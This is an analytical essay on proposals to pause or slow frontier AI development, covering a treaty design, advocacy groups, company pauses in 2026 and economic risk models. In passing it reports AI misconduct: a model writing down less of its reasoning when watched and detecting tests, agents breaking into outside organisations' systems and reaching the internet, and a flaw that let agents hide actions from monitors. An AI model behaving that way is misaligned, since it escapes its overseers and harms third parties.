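The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Hinton, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement had more than 100,000 signatures before the end of 2025.

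The statement's brevity made it easy for people with little else in common to sign. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how public support would be measured or which systems count as steps towards superintelligence. A signatory could want to stop the next chatbot, or could be happy with all of today's models and several generations after them.

David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". This would stop every leading laboratory from developing its next model, even if no one thought that model was close to superintelligence.

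### The agreement that MIRI proposes

Scher and colleagues published their proposal in November 2025 to show what a prohibition would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The coalition would control how much computation developers use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

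| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for roughly four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the training took at least a thousand times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised AI for tasks such as driving cars.

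To enforce the limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need regular physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

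The agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds every year. A hidden group of 16 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about two years to reach the upper limit. After five more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in three days, and eventually home computers would be enough. A sudden breakthrough could have the same effect with less warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

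Countries that refused to join would face controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in a 2023 essay for TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Without enforcement against these countries, the delay would be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company could catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

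Possible conditions for lifting the halt include years of proven success in alignment research, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Meeting them could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that during the halt people would lose the benefits of better AI, investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead.

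Supporters of a halt reject waiting until AI looks more dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. *Stop AI Now*, a post on LessWrong, adds that the heads of AI companies already say they would like to slow down but don't feel able to, so they may not be able to stop at the critical moment either.

The plan is already weaker than when it was proposed. It focuses on training because Scher and colleagues assumed that no existing model was dangerous just to run. They wrote that if AI became able to automate much of its own development, governments would have to control its use too, which would be more invasive. In September 2026 Amodei described early signs of this automation, with AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors.

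### Whether a halt would ever end

Some critics fear that a halt would set AI back too far. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post from 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress over a few years depends mainly on investment, which is driven by momentum and market sentiment. Over the long run it depends mainly on Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double their number of components about every two years. Wolajacy thinks that investors are easily frightened, citing the markets' reaction to the recent crisis over Jensen Huang. A pause would therefore probably bring on an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding, and leave only Moore's law. Wolajacy considers a world that never builds superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction and, like Bostrom, points out that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

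Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, had taken the opposite view on the same site three weeks earlier. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) sees little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people will not forget about it. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who does not want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again.

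Wolajacy is right that investment in AI is fragile. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that AI spending accounts for about half of American economic growth by some estimates, and that September's calls for a slowdown helped end a recovery in chip companies' shares. But a halt to new models would not make the existing ones worthless. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that they could support years of innovation and growth if companies kept building data centres. Much of the investment would then continue.

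By wolajacy's own reasoning, even a crash would not mean "never". If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a company that lost 90 per cent of its budget would need less than seven years to afford as much computing as before, and one that lost 99 per cent would need about 13 years.

Grace is also too confident, since societies do sometimes abandon impressive technologies. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and Concorde made its last flight in 2003 with no successor. But neither made much money, whereas superintelligence would promise enormous profits and cures for disease. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, another LessWrong post, predicts that people will want to resume once they have good reason to trust the AI systems.

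The terms of a halt are more likely than the stock market to prevent development from resuming. If governments banned the research for 30 years, most of the people who knew how to do it would retire or change careers. If lifting the halt required both the US and China to agree, either could keep it in place for its own advantage. And scientists might never reach a "broad consensus" about a system that nobody was allowed to build.

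How much this matters depends on whose interests count. A 50-year halt would be effectively permanent for most people alive today, because they would die before it ended. For someone who cares equally about future generations, 50 years is a small sacrifice for a safer start, and only a permanent halt would be a disaster. Wolajacy's fear is therefore much stronger on the person-affecting view, where it applies even to a halt that eventually ends.

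### Who would control the controllers

A halt would also give its enforcers a great deal of power. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, has called a strain of AI safety thinking "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age" because it would let a small group with specialised knowledge restrict everyone else. Jack Dorsey, who used to run Twitter, worries more about companies. He supports independent testing but opposes rules that would leave today's leading laboratories in control of the frontier. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes a similar dispute with two critics known as janus and antra, who oppose a pause because it would strengthen governments and committees. The post argues in response that committees with a serious task can do good work.

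Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence and controlled it, between one and ten people might hold more power than anyone in history, and if the company failed to control it, everyone might die. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi argues that even the laboratories' hopeful plans tend to end with people handing control to AI systems. The best way he knows to avoid this is not to build superintelligence.

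This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It is weaker against Dorsey, who hopes for a third outcome in which many competing developers have AI of similar strength and none can dominate. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or a century away, would see only drawbacks in the new powers.

The history of nuclear weapons offers some reassurance, since governments have controlled uranium for 80 years without inspecting people's homes. But they also treated physicists harshly at times. In 1954 the United States revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that dwelt on his politics and friendships. MIRI's rules would not cover ordinary computers, but tens of thousands of researchers could face questions about their work from a coalition led partly by a one-party state. Independent courts, published rules and a narrow definition of forbidden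 research would reduce the danger, at least in countries where the courts are already independent.

### PauseAI, StopAI and violence

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns by legal means, such as marches and lobbying. Its American branch, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she describes its first protests. One, outside Meta's building in San Francisco, opposed the release of language models that anyone could download. Another was one of seven worldwide aimed at the British government's 2023 AI safety summit. PauseAI US wants an international treaty to pause frontier development until it is safe to continue. Because this pause has no end date, it is a conditional halt.

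StopAI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, demands a permanent ban. Its members practise non-violent civil disobedience and have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, knowing that the police would arrest them. PauseAI wants to look like a movement that any voter could join, while StopAI hopes seeing people go to jail will persuade the public that the danger is real.

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from a former member of StopAI. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had alerted the police and AI companies. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan who, prosecutors said, was carrying a document warning of human extinction from AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted in its online forum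 but had no role in the organisation. That same month someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note opposing data centres, a grievance that may have nothing to do with superintelligence.

Critics say that telling people everyone will die invites violence. Someone will probably conclude that violence is justified, and campaigners have a duty to argue against that conclusion. They can use the argument for a halt to do so. A halt requires every developer in every country to stop, which only governments can bring about. An attack on one executive would not stop the research, and it would turn the public against the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares reject individual violence for this reason.

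### Checking compliance and keeping allies

Neither the United States nor China would halt development without being able to check that the other had stopped too, a condition campaigners often overlook when they demand a halt. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the tools for checking what chips are doing "are still being developed". In October 2026, he was one of more than two dozen researchers who proposed that manufacturers switch to chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. This would avoid part of the problem, though governments would still have to monitor the older chips in the meantime.

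Fithian is fairly optimistic because cheating would have to be enormous to matter, and a data centre larger than Central Park is hard to hide. But if the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors found 99 per cent of them, 200,000 would still be missing, about twice the minimum that Fithian gives for training Astra. Cheats would have to bring them together without anyone noticing, which is much harder than hiding them separately. A campaign could first ask for a register of chips and money to develop verification, which governments could begin now. Scher and colleagues do propose to build up to their agreement in stages.

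Certainty also turns people who agree about most things into opponents. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with Shapira, Elmore calls the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for taking a job at Anthropic. She also criticises Yudkowsky, Zvi and Shapira himself, who is a member of her organisation. Carlsmith would be a useful ally, because in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) he names the ability to restrain AI development as one of three things that safety depends on. Elmore defends public shaming by arguing that a cautious person at Anthropic still helps it to build more powerful AI, and that politeness has not stopped any company so far.

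Alexander supports a worldwide pause but opposes urging individual companies and countries to stop regardless of what their rivals do. He fears that the most careful developers would stop and leave the work to the rest. Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could stop on its own terms, move its staff to alignment work and resume training if nobody followed.

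Campaigners have also argued about how much doubt to admit in public. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, someone suggests "PauseAI: but not sure" as a slogan, and the idea gets a poor reception. A book or a speech has room to give a probability, even if a slogan doesn't. The claim that everyone will die fails to persuade listeners who put the risk at 10 per cent, although many of them would support a halt at that level.

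## The argument for slowing down to gain time for safety work

Many people who would not support a halt still want AI to advance more slowly. They think the danger is manageable if safety work has time to catch up:

1. The danger from advanced AI depends on how far its capabilities have run ahead of safety work.
2. Slower progress in capabilities would narrow this gap.
3. Developers and governments would use the extra time for safety work.
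4. So they should slow down.

Safety work includes alignment research, testing, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The argument appeals most to people who think this work is hard but feasible. Yudkowsky and Soares think an extra year or two would be far too short, and Barnett expects little benefit from any delay.

Premise 2 fails if safety work slows down along with everything else. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposes a pause partly because alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. The usual reply is that researchers could learn much more from existing models. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that Amodei believes today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and that slowing down could gain a year or two for it.

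### Four ways to slow down

| Form | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | At once | After a fixed period |
| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Just before a rival catches up |
| Triggered pause | When a model fails a safety test | When the model passes |
| Steady pacing | At once | When safety work has caught up |

Scott Alexander describes the surgical pause in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten summary of a 2023 debate. Like Bostrom's proposed pause once AGI arrives, it would begin only when researchers have more advanced AI to study. If China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years. A leading laboratory could even pause alone, because it would use up only its own lead. But Alexander admits that perhaps nobody will know when to pause or how long the lead is.

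A triggered pause replaces that judgement with a test, so it works only if the test can be trusted. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that when outside researchers examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. A rule for triggered pauses therefore has to cover unclear results. An unclear result stops developers if the rule requires them to stop unless a model passes, but not if they must stop only when a test reveals danger.

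Steady pacing needs a way to limit speed. Gan compares several suggested by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A government could require each company to spend at least 70 per cent of its computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. It could require companies to use only models at least nine months old for their AI research. Or it could cap the existential risk each company creates, for example at 1 per cent a month, as estimated by outside assessors.

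### From the 2023 letter to the incidents of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no major developer paused. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched xAI in July. At the debate that Alexander summarised a few months later, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most participants thought companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway.

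The 2026 calls to slow down came from inside the companies and followed actual incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

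On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and its website later listed 1,171. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories argued that companies may be close to automating AI research and that none of them can easily slow down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

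Amodei went further in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted capabilities to improve more slowly straight away, and gave the incidents and the early signs of AI improving itself as his reasons. The news agency ANI lists his three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. The industry coordinates its pace.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic took the first step on its own by agreeing to embedded evaluators, who would have access much like an employee's instead of testing a finished model from outside. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies.

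OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their work by then. The details of the summer pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reinforcement learning, mentioned in several rows, is training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
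| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

Anthropic also halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. All these pauses were far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. They gave the companies time to repair their security, but hardly enough to make progress on alignment.

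### What has happened since October

OpenAI began its September pause after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

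The restart depended on tests and repairs, which is better than a date chosen in advance. But OpenAI designed the tests, judged the results and told the public three weeks later. The day before the announcement, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the repairs. Embedded evaluators could check such repairs before training restarts, but access to a company would not give them the power to prevent a restart, which they would need to enforce a pause.

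In November, Pachocki proposed a common limit on capabilities based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, where a lower score is better. Laboratories would agree not to go below a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. (Perplexity as usually defined cannot fall below 1, so these figures are presumably on another scale, such as its logarithm.) Pachocki did not name a first limit. He conceded that the score does not directly track performance on the tasks people care about, and better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score.

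Amodei published a second essay on pacing around the end of November. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei lists five elements that any effective AI law should contain and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. He also says that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks "very small". Zvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead by example in his "race to the top", but Zvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and pushing others to do the same. The two companies' November releases show that the proposals had not yet stopped them from competing.

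### How much danger a pause removes

Models that already exist can still do harm during a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes the danger of keeping a model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second, but safety research then reduces both for every later model.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. The hazards add up over time, and a total of H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A short pause is worthwhile when

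m × A > w

where m is the rate at which safety research reduces later hazards, A is the total hazard still to come and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent, so H is 1.386. At the start, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause saves about 0.117. By month 16 the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the journey remains, that a pause adds danger.

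In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent if the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. This reduction depends on judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger. In surveys, AI researchers have given median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the risk, far below the scenario's 75.

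The scenario gives only limited support to a surgical pause. Under Gan's basic assumptions, the best time to pause is immediately. Waiting becomes better if the productivity of safety research triples as models improve and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. The best pause then starts after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. This small reduction in risk depends on somebody recognising the right moment. A laboratory that misjudged it could easily pause too late, because three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months.

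### Compute overhang

Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. This is computing power that accumulates during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Companies would keep buying chips, and the chips would keep improving, while nobody trained stronger models. Alexander explains that this could be worse than steady progress, because developers can find and fix problems in fairly simple systems when capability grows gradually, but after a sudden jump they might face a system far more powerful than any they had studied.

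In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that pauses for a year has four times as much when it resumes. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles. If the laboratory resumes at full speed, it does the remaining work in about 11 months instead of 18. It therefore finishes only five months later than it would have without the pause, and more than half of the time gained by pausing is lost.

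Gan finds that this rush can still reduce the danger, even if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the total hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous. It subtracts 0.201 later, because the laboratory spends less time with the most dangerous models before it reaches the end. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more danger than the rush removes.

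This result assumes that the danger ends once the most capable AI arrives, and that each advance is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. A critic could reject either assumption. In the scenario, the advances account for about 0.69, or half of the total hazard. If rushing made them 25 per cent more dangerous, it would add 0.17 to the hazard and cancel the whole benefit. People who worry about an overhang expect this kind of increase.

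Governments could avoid most of the problem by also limiting the speed of development after the pause. With four times the computing power, a laboratory could follow its original path by using an eighth of that power for capability research instead of half. The rest could go to customers or safety. Gan assumes such a limit in the calculation that reduces the risk to 15 per cent, so a pause that ends with a return to full speed would need a separate defence.

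### The lead that a pause uses up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country that stops while a rival six months behind carries on. The rival needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it gets about 80 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to learn, and the rival has to rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version of the model,

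catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the rival's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research. If u is 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the lead.

However, Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model to fit them, so the 12 months are not an independent finding. A rival that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

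It therefore matters how much China depends on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They can train on the answers of American models, adopt methods that others have proved and hear about promising ideas from published work or gossip. Some also obtain secrets from spies.

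On this view, the United States could restrict its companies' computing power and lose only part of its lead. If companies instead held finished models back for an extra six months of testing, China would have six months' less new material to learn from, and the lead might not shrink at all. Such a delay protects the public from a product that is not ready, but the developer can still build its next model in the meantime, so the gap between capability and safety work may keep growing inside the company.

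A pause by the leader alone can help as long as it ends before the rival catches up. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader pauses for a year, and 27 per cent if both do. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when either completes its development, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If both countries pause for two years, the risk is 7 per cent with that assumption and 79 per cent without it. Relying on the lower figures therefore requires an explanation of why one country's success would make the other's AI safe.

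A longer pause needs an agreement, and the agreement becomes harder to keep as computing power grows. At first, a rival that secretly resumed would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of the pause it would need fewer than six, so inspectors would have to find the cheating much sooner. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would agree to pause. Gan chose how much each country values winning and cooperating, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not predict how long a treaty would last.

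### Work that moves to less careful developers

Careful developers are the most likely to obey a pause. Belrose predicts that the least cautious researchers would move to countries without one, illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, and governments outside the agreement would invest more to take advantage of the pause. She adds that legal developers would look for loopholes, while safety researchers might have to wait for official permission to run experiments.

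Gan's model gives an idea of how much this could matter, although it assumes that the rival's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the leader uses only 2.5 per cent of its computing power to improve capabilities while the rival races, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 57 per cent, but 33 of those 57 points come from the rival. The slowdown still helps, but less than a calculation about the leader alone would suggest.

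The global risk depends heavily on the method of slowing down. Fixing the shares of computing power at 5 per cent for capabilities and 25 per cent for safety reduces the risk to 41 per cent. A cap on monthly risk raises it to 97 per cent, and a rule that makes laboratories use older models for research raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules would make the leader safer if it had no rival, but they slow it down mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and give the rival time to catch up.

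Belrose's prediction that researchers would move abroad is plausible, but there is little evidence of how many would go. Those who left would also need chips. A country that combined a slowdown with controls on chip exports would limit the damage from their leaving, but it would also worsen its relations with the countries it excluded.

### Whose lead a slowdown protects

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. In April, David Sacks said Anthropic was very good at releasing products and at "scaring people". Jack Dorsey wrote that "protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal'". The Indian Express reports that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the largest version of its model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it for propaganda and spam. OpenAI released it about nine months later and said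 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That episode is a fair reason to doubt predictions from the same people. But GPT-2 could only write text, and the agents of 2026 have already broken into other organisations' systems.

The terms of a slowdown show more clearly than its supporters' motives whom it would benefit. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. A rule that halved everyone's speed would protect its position, because the rival would need a year to reach the leader's present level. A rule that stopped everyone from going beyond the leader's present model for a year would let the rival catch up. Pachocki's limit on scores would work in the second way, so OpenAI would lose some of its lead if the limit were close to its latest model. The suspicion will be much harder to dismiss if the leading companies support only rules that keep the order as it is.

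Mark Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns. He says it did this because it was right for people and for the company, and that it didn't demand that its rivals do the same. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is also wary of "imposing things on everybody else", but he wants enforceable standards and independent testing.

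The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic support Zuckerberg up to a point, since nobody forced either company to stop. But they lasted only days or weeks, and a company risks losing more the longer it waits. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Most of the harm to outsiders also doesn't affect a company's incentives. Zuckerberg's argument therefore applies to delaying a faulty product, but not to pausing for a year of safety research that mostly benefits other people.

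### Pauses that end on a date

A slowdown typically fails if it ends on a set date rather than when the safety work has succeeded. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months and suggested work for that time, but the six-month minimum did not depend on finishing the work. A company that knows the end date can use the pause to prepare its next training run, then resume on that date even if researchers have learned nothing.

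The opposite kind of rule has a drawback too. The table below uses Gan's scenario to compare a fixed 12-month pause, in which safety research continues at its usual level, with a fixed limit on monthly risk. The risks in the second column come from the paper's pause formula, with computing power held constant during the pause.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause | Delay with a monthly risk limit |
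|---|---|---|
| As expected | 40% | 12 months |
| Half as high | 57% | 25 months |
| A quarter as high | 67% | 52 months |

A fixed pause makes the delay predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. A limit on monthly risk makes the risk in each month more predictable, but the delay is uncertain and could easily exceed the lead over a rival. The limit also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If safety research is half as productive as expected, the limit raises the chance of catastrophe by almost seven percentage points compared with full speed, because the laboratory spends so long near the maximum allowed risk.

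A government might therefore want to promise both a limit on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. In the scenario, without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Halving the danger takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to that research, so reaching the limit takes at least 17 months. Development may last 30 months in total, so there is enough time. But if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as expected, no policy can keep both promises. Gan describes a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the expected level. It leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

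In a well-designed pause, the government would specify in advance what result ends the pause and which outsiders judge whether developers have achieved it. It would also decide what to do if the lead is nearly gone before the work is finished. The options would then be to accept more risk, let the rival go ahead or seek an agreement, and a government that had postponed the decision would have very little time to make it.

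## Speeding up protective technologies first

Slowing down AI capabilities helps only if safety work continues in the meantime. Differential development makes this difference in speed the main aim and extends it to every kind of technology, so that protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but one breach could be fatal if the technology were a tiny machine that copied itself in the wild. People can still influence how quickly each technology arrives, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack. In biology, he would promote vaccines, antiviral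 drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 15, and each year with the weapon but without the defence carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster.

| Policy | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of disaster in between |
|---|---|---|---|
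| No change | Year 10 | Year 15 | 9.6% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 4.9% |
| Everything half as fast | Year 20 | Year 30 | 18.3% |
| Defence alone five years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | None |
| Weapon alone five years later | Year 15 | Year 15 | None |

If the danger from a weapon depends on how long people go without a defence against it, developing every technology twice as fast roughly halves that danger, which accelerationists can fairly count in their favour. Going faster would not help if the danger came from experiments with the weapon, because people would do the same experiments in half the time.

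### Buterin's d/acc

The best-known version of the idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) responded to Marc Andreessen's manifesto a month after it appeared. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit will not automatically find the best direction.

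He called his philosophy d/acc. The "acc" means acceleration, as in e/acc, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He connects these meanings by arguing that people who can easily defend themselves have less need for a powerful ruler to protect them. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive as a country where local governments and referendums decide a great deal. Similarly, a society that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to police infected people.

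*My techno-optimism* divides defence into four kinds:

| Kind | Protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Local production of essentials, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Vaccines, air filters, tests of wastewater |
| Digital | Hacking and theft | Secure chips in phones, cryptographic proofs |
| Informational | Scams and falsehoods | Readers' corrections on social media, prediction markets |

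Digital protective technologies differ from informational ones in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Someone who empties another person's online wallet is plainly a thief, but people may disagree about whether a post on social media is misinformation.

### If defence falls behind

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) addressed the objection to his first essay that he found most compelling. Critics in AI safety had told him that AGI might be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. They argued that defenders would not have time to build everything he wanted, so governments would also have to slow down dangerous technologies.

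His first answer was legal liability. Courts could hold the users, providers and developers of an AI system responsible for the harm it does. He also suggested making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe. A power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers.

If liability was not enough, he wanted the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would authorise every chip or none, so a government could not exempt its own army. In Gan's model, a 90 per cent cut would slow research to about a third of its usual speed, and a 99 per cent cut would slow it to a tenth.

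Buterin would use this power only after warning signs of catastrophe, much as a triggered pause starts after a failed test. The plan fits awkwardly with decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could stop industrial AI worldwide by withholding its signature. A body that did so would also switch off AI in the countries that support it, which should discourage abuse. But chips made before the rule would lack the device. Buterin calls both measures temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer now may run on a laptop in five years.

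### Vaccines and clean air

The general argument has three premises:

1. People can tell which technologies favour defence over attack.
2. Funders and governments can steer development towards them.
3. The defences can arrive before the dangers.
4. So people should speed up those technologies first.

Air filters fit premises 1 and 3 well. A filter removes a virus from a room whether the virus evolved naturally or came from a laboratory, and it is hard to use as a weapon. Building owners can also install filters years before an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If cleaner air halves that number, and masks and staying at home cut the remainder by 40 per cent, each infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out.

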